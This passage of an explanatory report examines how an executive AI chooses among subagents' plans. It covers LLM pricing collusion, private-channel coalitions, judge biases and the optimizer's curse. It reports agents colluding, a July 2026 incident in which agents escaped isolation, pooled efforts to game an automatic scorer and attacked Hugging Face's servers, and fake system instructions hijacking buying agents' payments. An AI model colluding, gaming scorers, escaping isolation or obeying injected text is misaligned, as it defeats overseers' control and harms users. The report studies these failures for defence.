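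These agents had no memory between periods, but each prompt contained the last 100 periods of prices and the notes the agent had written one period earlier. This was enough for something like punishment to develop. Agents tended to cut their price after a rival's cut and raise it after a rival's rise, and the reaction faded over several periods. To test whether the notes mattered, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

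The sellers can also divide the market instead of matching prices, as agents that sold several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). Dividing the market is close to the vendors taking turns.

The information agents see makes a large difference to their prices. In Bichler and colleagues' market, language-model agents kept prices high when they set a new price every period after reading the full recent history of both sellers' prices. Agents that read only summaries, and updated a set of price probabilities every 25 or 50 periods, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. The two designs differ in several ways, so the summaries alone may not explain the result. Hiding information from one agent didn't reliably prevent high prices. When an agent with the full history faced one that couldn't see its rival's prices, the first could hold a high price while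 the second learned to stay just below it, and both prices could remain above cost.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI sellers keep prices high when they differ from one another. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and the prompt set how far ahead each agent should look when maximising profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
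|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program, a simpler kind of learner | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results fit the repeated-game theory fairly well. Patience matters, and five sellers couldn't sustain the collusion that two could. But three sellers charged more than two did, so adding one more subagent is not a dependable way to prevent collusion. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one is more worrying, because the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. The difference in ability slowed collusion but didn't reduce it.

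A seller in these markets earns money every period, while a subagent's reward depends on how a developer trained or instructed it. If a subagent's goal covers only the current job, it resembles the short-sighted sellers, and tacit collusion is much less of a concern. Repeated rounds become dangerous when subagents have long-run goals and records of past rounds.

### Agents with a private channel

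*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are supposed to work as a team. The agents divided up software tasks, hospital resources or meeting times. The researchers gave two members of some teams a private channel, without telling them to misuse it, and compared these teams with others that had only a public channel. They measured collusion by whether the pair did better relative to the other members, and separately by having a model rate the messages from 0 to 5.

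The pair's advantage increased with 11 of 19 models, but the message rating rose by at least one point with only two. When the pair were instructed to maximise their own joint reward, each effect appeared with 15 of the 19.

The count of 11 is weak evidence by itself. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of 19 would rise about a third of the time. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, which could help them even if they did not intend to exploit the others. One private message that the paper gives as an example of unprompted collusion is mostly about avoiding duplicate work. The evidence from prompted pairs is much stronger and shows that most models will favour a coalition when told to.

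The agents' messages often did not match their actions. Some pairs planned to collude but then made harmless choices, while others gained an advantage with little sign of it in their messages. An executive that reads only the messages will therefore miss some collusion and raise false alarms about pairs that act harmlessly. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments.

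### The July 2026 incident

The clearest case of explicit coordination occurred in July 2026, among agents that OpenAI had intended to keep isolated from one another. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent researchers to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

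The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym can't be broken into in the intended way, which left many agents with impossible tasks. These agents worked together on ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Subagents could collude in the same way against an executive that scores plans automatically, by pooling what they learn about its scoring.

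Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, so the group held together despite its size. But this isn't a fair test of Drexler's proposal, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model and nothing rewarded them for exposing the others. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a second model did join. The agents also weren't rivals, because one agent's passing score did not disadvantage the others. Proposers would have more reason to betray one another if only one proposal could be chosen.

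Some agents cooperated more than the repeated-game model predicts. They ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the others. A purely self-interested subagent would never do this in its last round. Several reasoned that they were already unlikely to pass, so they had less to lose, but Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers". A researcher suggested that earlier training to collaborate with other agents might explain this inclination. If subagents care about one another's success, an executive can't rely on short memories and a known last round to stop them colluding.

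In the same investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts for the investigators and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators found no case in which it lied to protect the agents, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Most of those agents were copies of a different model, so this looks more like credulity than loyalty to its own copies. A controlled test would have the same reviewer judge identical conduct by its own copies and by other models.

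The investigators spent six days on site and could check only part of the AI-written analysis themselves, so the finer details are less certain than the main events.

### Countermeasures

Changing the instructions is easy and helps somewhat. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting the damages a firm could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for such a market. The study was small and used only one model, which colluded less than GPT-4 even without the remedies. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that telling each subagent to consider only the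 current job may also help.

An executive can do the equivalent of adding the extra seller by drafting a plan itself or sampling one from another model. In the vendors' arrangement, an outside plan worth only 4 would beat both C and E every month, as long as the outsider didn't learn to collude too.

Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing a team's private channel and verifying agents' claims instead of accepting them from messages each significantly reduced collusion. Auditing works only on channels that the designer knows about. The July incident shows how much can happen on a channel nobody planned, so designers need to test isolation as a security measure instead of just assuming it.

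The pricing experiments give some support for mixing different kinds of agent to prevent collusion. Mixing very different algorithms disrupted collusion, but mixing language models of two sizes did not. None of these experiments used subagents that propose whole plans to an executive.

The case for rewarding informers is still theoretical. In the vendors' game, a reward of 8 for subagent 2, equal to one win, would raise the minimum discount factor at which it would keep colluding from 0.62 to 0.78. But if its discount factor were 0.95, colluding would be worth about 78 to it, and the reward would have to be around 70 to make it inform. Rewards that large would encourage false accusations.

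With a threshold, the executive doesn't have to detect collusion. Subagents that collude perfectly are no worse than one subagent that holds all their options, and Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee of half the ideal covers that case under their assumptions. With a threshold of 5, the vendors could no longer use C or E. The best they could do is take turns with B and D, which would give the executive an average of 6.5. As with a single subagent, this works only if the executive can't relax the threshold when the subagents hold out. A threshold also doesn't help if the subagents have worked out how to inflate their scores, or if the executive inflates them itself.

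## How the executive ranks the options

The executive can choose a poor option even when every subagent honestly offers a good one. In the database example, two numerical limits ruled out two of the three plans. Often, though, several plans satisfy every limit, and the executive needs a judge, usually a language model, to rank them. How well the judge chooses depends partly on how many options it reads at once and how the system combines its verdicts.

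### Procedures and their cost

In the simplest procedure, the judge scores each option alone, say from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two options together and picks the better one. The system can compare every pair and choose the option with the most wins, or run a tournament to make fewer model calls. A knockout tournament drops an option after one loss, double elimination drops it after two, and a Swiss tournament keeps every option in and pairs those with similar records.

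The judge can also read all the options and rank them in a single call. If some options give the same answer, the system can combine that ranking with a vote.

| Procedure | Judge calls for n options | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | none | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking the whole list | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking combined with a vote | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Scoring each option alone | n | 8 | 16 |
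| Swiss tournament | (n/2) × log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded up | 12 | 32 |
| Double elimination | 2n − 2 or 2n − 1 | 14 or 15 | 30 or 31 |
| Comparing every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |

Calls differ in size. One that ranks 16 long plans has to take in all 16, while a pairwise call takes in two.

*Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) also lists methods borrowed from sorting. One of them goes through the list once, comparing the current winner with the next option. With eight options, this takes seven comparisons, the same as a knockout, but it is riskier. Suppose only one option is right, and the judge prefers it to a wrong one 88% of the time. It must win three comparisons to survive a knockout, which has a probability of 0.88³, or about 0.68. In a single pass, an option at the start of the list must win all seven, which has a probability of 0.88⁷, or about 0.41.

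### Scoring alone or comparing

Scoring each option on its own often produces ties. When judges scored pieces of code from 1 to 5 in *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), about half the judgments were ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot requests, and 67% of the pairs of answers tied.

A judge's overall correlation with reference ratings can also overstate how well it chooses among answers to the same request. In Landesberg's test, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same request. A judge can raise its overall correlation by giving high marks to answers to easy requests, but this doesn't help an executive choose among four answers to one request. Picking the top-scored answer captured only 21% of the improvement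 that perfect selection would bring over a random choice. In a further test with two answers per request, comparing them directly raised this share from 21.1% to 61.2%.

Splitting the judgment into separate criteria also helps. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) ran a knockout tournament among eight answers to each problem, using competition mathematics, hard multiple-choice questions and chess problems. Five prompted judges voted on each match, each considering one aspect of the answers, such as factual accuracy or logical soundness. The table shows the share of problems solved with answers from GPT-5.2. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and the chess task is to complete a legal move.

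| Procedure | AIME | HMMT | Legal chess move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 66.0% | 26.9% | 52.7% |
| Pairs, with five general verdicts per match | 69.3% | 31.2% | 61.7% |
| Five criteria, each option judged alone | 78.0% | 36.6% | 62.0% |
| Five criteria, in pairs | 82.7% | 39.8% | 70.0% |

Comparing options in pairs using criteria worked best, but the criteria seem to matter more than the pairing. In nine of ten tests with answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging each option alone on five criteria beat comparing pairs without criteria, though sometimes by less than a point. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Landesberg's result, because five separate approvals give six possible scores and draw on different considerations, so they may lose less information than a single coarse score.

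Asking the same general question again is much less useful. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes the standard technique of taking the majority of several judgments. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, using five general verdicts per match instead of one improved results by only 0.7 to 3.2 points.

The user can also define "better" through the choice of criteria. When Guan and Du added a judge for conciseness and counted its vote three times, the chosen AIME solutions became 13% to 16% shorter, and the number of math problems solved correctly fell by at most three in any setting. For the database move, the company could give extra weight to how easily a plan can be undone.

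With eight options, five criteria and both orders of presentation, a knockout takes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 calls, and comparing every pair takes 280. On the chess task in the table, comparing every pair raised accuracy from 70.0% to 75.7%, which closed more than half of the selection gap, since coverage was 80%. Double elimination reached 72.3% and a Swiss tournament 70.3%. A short program would suit this task better than a judge, because it can check whether a chess move is legal.

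### How groups lose right answers

Subagents can discuss their answers instead of leaving the choice to a judge. Discussion did little to close the 13-to-14-point gap between coverage and accuracy that Ji and colleagues found on medical questions.

| Method | Right answers | Tokens, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.88% | 1.00 |
| Vote among five | 41.06% | 4.96 |
| Anonymous board with everyone's evidence | 41.89% | 6.07 |
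| Committee that reads and revises | 42.20% | 10.73 |

In the committee, each agent answered, read the others' answers and evidence, and then answered again before a judge decided. The committee scored 1.14 points higher than voting but used about twice as many tokens. The gain from the evidence board was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Discussion usually failed to correct popular mistakes. When the most common first answer was wrong but at least one agent had the right one, the committee still reported the common wrong answer 73% of the time, and the evidence board did so 60% of the time. In a separate test of four communication patterns, more than 90% of discussions ended after one round under the normal stopping rule. Forcing all of them to run for six rounds raised the cost to between 33 and 49 times that of one agent but didn't consistently improve accuracy.

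All five agents ran on the same model at temperature zero, so they had few different ideas to exchange. Agents that use different models or have different information might gain more from talking.

### When a judge can recognise a right answer

Ji and colleagues then studied the judge on its own. They collected at least 16 attempts at each question, with their reasoning, and drew groups of eight. A judge read the reasoning, without labels showing which answer each attempt had chosen, and ranked all eight attempts. They measured reliability by how often the judge ranked a right attempt above a wrong one from the same group. Guessing would give 50%.

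The judge's reliability depended heavily on how often the model answered the question correctly. Across 15,336 questions from four collections, the judge did worse than guessing on those the model got right least often. Its reliability rose steeply as correct attempts became more common, and the fitted curve had completed half its rise by the time 14.7% of attempts were correct.

The judge's difficulty seems to come from the questions themselves. When a model rarely finds the right answer to a question, its wrong arguments are hard to tell from its right ones, and may be more persuasive. The pattern remained when the researchers gave the judge groups with exactly two right and six wrong attempts, so the judge doesn't do better only because it sees more right options.

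An executive's judge is weakest on tasks where good options are rare, which is where the executive most needs it. Even so, choosing the option the judge ranked highest beat voting by 6 points on questions where between 0 and 12.5% of attempts were right. A judge doesn't have to be very good to beat voting on these questions, because a rare correct answer almost never wins a vote.

The pattern also varied with the model that wrote the options. When Xiaomi's Mimo v2.5 wrote them with reasoning turned off, the judge's reliability hardly depended on how common correct attempts were. With reasoning turned on, reliability again rose steeply as correct attempts became more common, although it averaged 85% in both cases. A judge's reliability with one set of subagents is therefore a poor predictor of its reliability with another.

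The judge relied on the reasons attached to each answer. In 713 groups where wrong attempts outnumbered right ones, it ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 68% of right-wrong pairs when it saw both answers and reasons, and in 65% when it saw answers alone. When the researchers attached each attempt's reasons to a different answer, the figure fell to 48%. So subagents should send reasons with their plans, but an executive that relies on those reasons can be misled by a subagent that argues well for a bad plan.

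### Combining the ranking with a vote

A ranking and a vote contain different information. The vote shows how many independent attempts reached an answer, while the ranking reflects what the judge made of each argument. Ji and colleagues combined them by giving each option a weight that depends on its rank:

```
weight of an option = (n − r)^t

n = number of options
r = rank, counting from 0 at the top
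t = how strongly the ranking counts
```

The system adds up the weights of the options that give the same answer and reports the answer with the highest total. When t = 0, every option has a weight of 1, so the rule is an ordinary vote.

Suppose five subagents each recommend an approach to the database move. The judge ranks a live copy first, a gradual move second, and three plans for a Sunday shutdown third to fifth. With five options and t = 2, the weights from top to bottom are 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1.

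| t | Live copy | Gradual move | Shutdown | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Shutdown |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 25 | 16 | 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 | Live copy |

At t = 2, the judge's top-ranked option outweighs the bottom three combined, but it doesn't always win. If the second- and third-ranked options gave the same answer, their total of 16 + 9 = 25 would tie with the top option's score, and a third option with that answer would put it ahead.

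The right t depends on the number of options. With five options and t = 3, the top weight is 125 and the other four add up to 100, so the judge's favourite always wins regardless of the votes. With eight options, that doesn't happen until t = 5. A developer who changes the number of subagents would have to choose t again.

Ji and colleagues tested the rule on 81,390 fixed groups of eight attempts, so every method chose from the same options:

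| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One attempt at random | 42.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.8% |
| The judge's top-ranked option | 69.0% |
| Mixed rule, t between 2 and 4 | 70.8% to 71.0% |

Most of the improvement over voting came from the judge, and the vote added nearly another 2 points. On questions where more than 62.5% but not all of the attempts were right, taking the judge's top choice scored 3.2 points lower than voting. This makes sense because a large majority of right attempts wins nearly every vote, while the judge sometimes picks a wrong one.

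The advantage over voting also shrank as the groups grew. With two options, the judge's favourite was right 13.5 points more often than the vote, since a vote between two different answers is a tie that has to be broken at random. With 14 options the judge's lead was 0.75 points, and with 16 it was 0.34 points behind. Neither figure differed reliably from zero. A company that can run 16 attempts at a question with a short answer might do as well without a judge.

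That crossover varies, however. With 16 attempts by Mimo without its optional reasoning, voting got 20.3% right, while choosing the judge's favourite got 57.7% right. Wrong answers were so common that adding more answers didn't help the vote.

The way the experiment generated options may have favored the judge over voting. To get varied arguments, the researchers told the model to consider a particular answer choice on each attempt, and rotated through the choices. The model could still choose another answer, but the instruction may have produced more wrong attempts than ordinary sampling would, which hurts voting. The comparison is fair for these groups of options, but the judge's lead of 5 to 7 points could be smaller for others.

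### Order, length and the judge's own style

Model judges also respond to features unrelated to quality, such as the order of the options. Before correcting for order, Guan and Du found that the option shown first won 32% to 68% of comparisons, depending on the task and the model that wrote the options. A fixed correction for order would fail because the bias could reverse direction even with the same judge. On HMMT problems, GPT-5-mini chose the answer shown first 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written the answers, and 68% of the time when the much smaller Qwen3-8B had.

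Guan and Du instead had the judge make each comparison twice, once in each order. They kept the verdict if it stayed the same and otherwise chose at random. This doubles the number of calls but stops the order from systematically favouring either option. An executive that ranks a whole list could rank it several times, shuffling it each time.

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues (2024), cited by Ji and colleagues, built a version of the AlpacaEval test that corrects for length. In the database example, the gradual move takes the most explaining, so it might rank higher just because its plan is longer. Asking every subagent for a plan of about the same length should help, though it won't remove the bias if one subagent fills the space with padding.

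A judge may also favour text it wrote itself, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, so using a judge from a different developer is a partial remedy at best. Removing the subagents' names from their plans is also only a partial remedy, because a model can prefer its own style without identifying the author.

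### Taking the first proposal

All of these procedures assume that the executive waits for the options before it chooses, but agents that manage their own conversations often don't wait. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents bought restaurant meals or building work for customers, and other agents sent proposals on behalf of the businesses. The buying agents had instructions to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

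The agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. When hiring contractors, even GPT-4.1, which spread its choices the most, took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first typically gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

The agents seem to have stopped at the first acceptable offer instead of comparing several. This differs from a judge's preference for whatever appears first on a page. In a separate test with three identical businesses, the stronger models chose almost evenly among positions in the list of search results, while the small Qwen3-4B chose the last position 57% or 67% of the time. Stopping early can be sensible when delay is harmful, and Smith's Contract Net allowed managers to do it deliberately. But the buying agents had been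 told to find the lowest price, and an agent can't confirm that an offer is the lowest without seeing others.

Giving the agents more businesses to consider made their customers worse off. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total value to customers, minus what they paid, fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and therefore accept worse early offers.

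An executive should be much easier to protect than a shopper in an open market. Ordinary code can collect the subagents' proposals until all have replied or a deadline passes, then shuffle them before showing them to the executive, so that a fast subagent gains nothing from its speed. The models in the experiment are about a year old, and newer ones may be less likely to accept an early offer, but a few lines of code are safer than relying on that.

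Some businesses in the market also tried to manipulate the buyers with false awards, invented reviews or text written to look like system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The fake system instructions often led buyers using GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the manipulative business. An executive faces the same risk when it reads plans from a vendor's subagent, because the plan's author may also have an interest in what the executive chooses.

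### Checking a plan for errors

A judge reviewing a written plan often has to find mistakes instead of recognising an answer. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 recordings of people carrying out household tasks, such as preparing food, through a virtual robot. A judge marked each step that was unnecessary or contradictory and listed any that were missing. A second model revised the sequence, and the judge checked it again, for up to five rounds.

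Such a judge's precision is the share of its objections that are correct, and its recall is the share of real errors that it finds. The ranges below cover four models in the revising role.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 96–99% | 84–89% |
| GPT o4-mini | 80–91% | 85–90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89–93% | 75–81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98–100% | 62–68% |

The paper's summary reports up to 90% recall and 100% precision, but different judges achieved those figures. DeepSeek-R1 was almost never wrong when it objected, yet it missed about a third of the errors. When a judge like that finds no errors in a plan, this is weak evidence that the plan is sound. If a plan contains three errors and the judge finds each with probability 0.65, independently of the others, it finds all three 27% of the time. At 0.87, which is typical of Gemini 2.5 here, it finds all three 66% of the time.

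Low recall can also distort the ranking. If the executive prefers the plan with the fewest objections, it will tend to choose plans whose errors are hard to see. In the household tasks, judges missed errors that depended on steps far apart, such as picking up an object long before using it. Judges could miss a serious fault in a database plan for the same reason, such as deleting the old records at step 12 when a check at step 30 still needs them. Judges also made false objections. One objected to placing a second plate on a dinner table because the step looked like a repetition.

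If the executive discards a plan at the first objection, the judge's precision matters a great deal. If an objection only triggers a closer look, the executive can tolerate more false alarms and should prefer a judge with high recall, especially when a missed error could destroy data.

These were recordings of human behaviour, and many of the errors were only wasted steps. Model-written plans probably contain different errors. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an executive's situation because it studies AI agents doing customer service and data analysis. Judges flagged steps that looked wrong, and three experienced data scientists reviewed the flags and the judges' explanations. For the best judge, the reviewers agreed about 88% of the time that the flagged step contained an error, but only about 65% of the time that the explanation was also right. An executive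 that sends a plan back with the judge's comments would therefore often ask for the wrong repair. The reviewers looked only at flagged steps, so the study doesn't estimate how many errors the judges missed.

### From known answers to open-ended plans

Most of this evidence comes from questions with an answer key, and some of it doesn't apply to plans. Voting is the clearest example, because it requires matching answers. The executive could group plans by approach and count them, as in the worked example, but two plans for a live copy can share an approach and still differ in the one detail that determines whether each works. The accuracy figures for the mixed rule, and the point at which voting becomes as accurate as the judge, are therefore weak evidence about plans.

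Some wrong choices between plans are also worse than others. Choosing the second-best plan may do almost no harm, whereas choosing one that loses records could be a disaster, but a selection gap counts each as one failure. Guan and Du tried a graded task in which the model suggested a chess move and a chess program scored the resulting position in pawns. Compared with voting, their knockout raised the average score from 1.87 to 1.98 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.03 to 0.17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They take this as a sign that the method suits open-ended tasks. The scores are hard to interpret, though, because a forced checkmate counted as 100 pawns, so a single one could move the average over 300 positions by a third of a pawn, more than either gain.

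The advice to use separate criteria has a better chance of carrying over. In the planning test by Sun and colleagues, the judging model graded each plan on whether it reaches the goal, covers everything needed, respects the constraints and follows logically. It did not mark a plan down for differing from the reference solution if the plan was feasible and satisfied the constraints. The most common fault in GPT-5's plans was breaking a stated constraint, which occurred in 16.4% of them, followed by logical errors at 6.3%. This is encouraging, because a judge can look for broken constraints by checking the plan against each line of the brief. But the judging model had a reference solution, and an executive normally has none. A judge also cannot tell from the text alone that a plan rests on a wrong assumption about the old server.

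The biases probably carry over too, and may be worse, because order, length and style can affect the ranking more when two plans are hard to compare on their merits. A company can measure the effect of order by having its judge rank the plans from past projects in both orders and checking how often the ranking changes. This tests the judge's consistency. Its accuracy is harder to test, because the company usually knows how only one of those plans turned out.

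A ranking shows only which plan is better, so after a knockout or pairwise contest the executive still has to give the winner an absolute score and compare it with the threshold. That score is likely to be too high even if the judge is unbiased.

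## Why the chosen option tends to be overestimated

Even an unbiased judge overrates some options and underrates others. These errors average out across all the options, but the executive picks the one with the highest score, and an option is more likely to score highest if the judge has overrated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

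*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-step proof. The "chosen" option is the one with the highest score, and the "best" option is the one with the highest true value. These may be different options.

```
score(chosen) − value(chosen)
   ≥ score(chosen) − value(best)     because value(best) ≥ value(chosen)
   ≥ score(best) − value(best)       because score(chosen) ≥ score(best)
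```

The last line is the judge's error on a particular option whose identity doesn't depend on the scores, so it averages zero. The first line is the overestimate, and its average can't be below zero. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow a particular distribution.

### The size of the overestimate

Suppose the true values of 10 options follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the judge's errors follow the same distribution independently. The judge's score for each option is its true value plus the error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the winner's score averages √2 × 1.54 ≈ 2.18. Because value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, on average half of the winning score, or 1.09, is true value and the other half is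 error.

| Options | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

More options still help in this model. Going from 10 to 100 raises the chosen option's true value by about 0.7, but raises its score by about 1.4. An executive that treated the scores as accurate would overestimate the gain by a factor of two, and might use more subagents than the true gain justifies.

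The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, because the errors then decide the winner. With three equal options, it averages 85% of the standard deviation of the errors. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 54%, and the executive picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, it is only 7%. (The 2006 paper gave 22% for the middle case. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this after finding a mistake in their simulation.)

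Errors that all the options share don't add to the curse. If all three database plans rely on the same low estimate of the data volume, their scores rise together and the executive's choice stays the same. The shared error can still make the executive accept a plan when it should have rejected all three.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the executive knew about such options beforehand. For normal distributions, this pulls every score towards the average:

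```
corrected score = average + w × (score − average)

w = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)
```

In the example above, w is 1/2, and the correction turns the winner's 2.18 into 1.09, which is exactly its average true value.

Suppose migration plans average 50 points, and both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 10. The correction then lowers a winning score of 72 to 61. If the executive's threshold is 65, it would have accepted the plan on the raw score, but it should now reject all the plans and ask for new ones. When every score is equally noisy, the correction doesn't change the order of the options, so it affects only decisions that depend on the size of a score, such as whether it meets a threshold.

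Ben-Haim objects that the executive needs a source for these distributions. A company with enough finished projects can estimate w from them. If plans that scored 10 points above average turned out 5 points better than average, w is about 0.5. The company usually knows only how the chosen plans turned out, but this has little effect on the estimate if it chose them by score alone. The judge can also score the same plan several times, but this measures only the random part of the error. It misses any mistake the judge makes every time, so the resulting w is too high.

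Companies that test changes to their websites have a similar problem when they use the same experiment to pick a change and to report how well it worked. Mudd and four co-authors (2025) found that the overestimation grows with the random noise in the experiment and is smaller when the true effect is large. They correct for it with a form of shrinkage.

### Noisy scores win too often

Correcting for overestimation can change which option is chosen when some scores are noisier than others. A reader of the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an accurate label of 50. The other nine have labels that are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine contain 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the best choice even though five others have higher labels.

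Choosing the highest raw score strongly favors options with noisy scores, even when they are just as good on average. Suppose the true values of ten plans follow a standard normal distribution, and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for five plans and 2 for the other five. One of the five noisy plans gets the highest raw score about 78% of the time. If the precise scores are multiplied by their correct weight of 0.8 and the noisy scores by theirs of 0.2, a precise plan ranks first about 78% of the time.

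| Rule | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|
| Highest raw score among all ten | about 0.8 |
| Highest score among the five precise ones | about 1.0 |
| Highest corrected score among all ten | about 1.1 |

An executive that uses raw scores would do better to discard plans with noisy scores. A plan's score may be noisy because the plan is vague or because its approach is new to the judge. Correcting for this noise penalises both kinds of plan, which is reasonable for a vague plan but undesirable for a good new idea. The executive may benefit from getting a better estimate of a promising but uncertain plan before deciding.

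### When more options lower the true value

So far, collecting more options has always raised the true value of the chosen option, but it may not if the judge has a fault that affects its highest scores.

Suppose 5% of the plans a subagent writes are worthless but get the highest scores, perhaps because they promise no interruption at all and the judge believes them. The judge ranks the other 95% perfectly, and their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With n plans, the executive avoids a worthless one only if none of the n is worthless, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. The best of n genuine plans is worth n/(n + 1) on average. The winner's average true value is therefore

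```
value(n) = 0.95ⁿ × n / (n + 1)
```

| Plans | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

In this example, the executive does best when it chooses among four plans. With 20, it does worse than if it had taken the first plan it received. This judge still ranks about 90% of pairs correctly, so it would score very well on an ordinary test of ranking accuracy.

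Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the general case in terms of a calibration curve. Let Q(u) be the average true value of options whose score beats a share u of all the options the model could produce. Then

```
value(n) = average of Q(u) over u from 0 to 1, with weight n × uⁿ⁻¹
```

As n grows, the weight moves towards the top of the curve. At n = 64, half of it lies on roughly the top 1% of scores. The true value can fall as n grows only if Q slopes downward somewhere, meaning that options with higher scores in that range are worse.

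### The turning-point theorem

A 2022 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton is the best-known early measurement of this kind of decline. They used one reward model to stand in for true value and trained others to imitate it. Selecting outputs by the imitations' scores at first raised the original model's score and then lowered it.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove what shapes the curve can take. Their theorem states that as n grows, the average true value under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This leaves four regimes:

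| Regime | True value as n grows |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls from the start |

The theorem does not hold in general, because it allows the true value to depend on the score in any way. Suppose an option is worth 1 if its score lies between the 80th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. The average true value of the chosen option then rises from 0.15 with one option to 0.45 with 5, falls to 0.02 with 100, and rises again to nearly 1 with 100,000. A developer who raises n until the results get worse may therefore stop too early.

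Gui and colleagues prove a version that avoids this problem, in which the curve for best-of-n can't have more turning points than the calibration curve. Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds when Q turns at most once. That seems plausible for many judges, but a developer has to check it, and can't tell from a sample of 32 options what would happen with 1,000.

### Which scoring errors cause the decline

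Gui and colleagues also worked out the long-run result when each score is the true value plus an independent error and true values have a maximum.

- With normal errors, very large errors are so rare that a very high score is good evidence of a good option. The true value keeps rising towards the maximum.
- With Laplace errors, which are large somewhat more often, it levels off.
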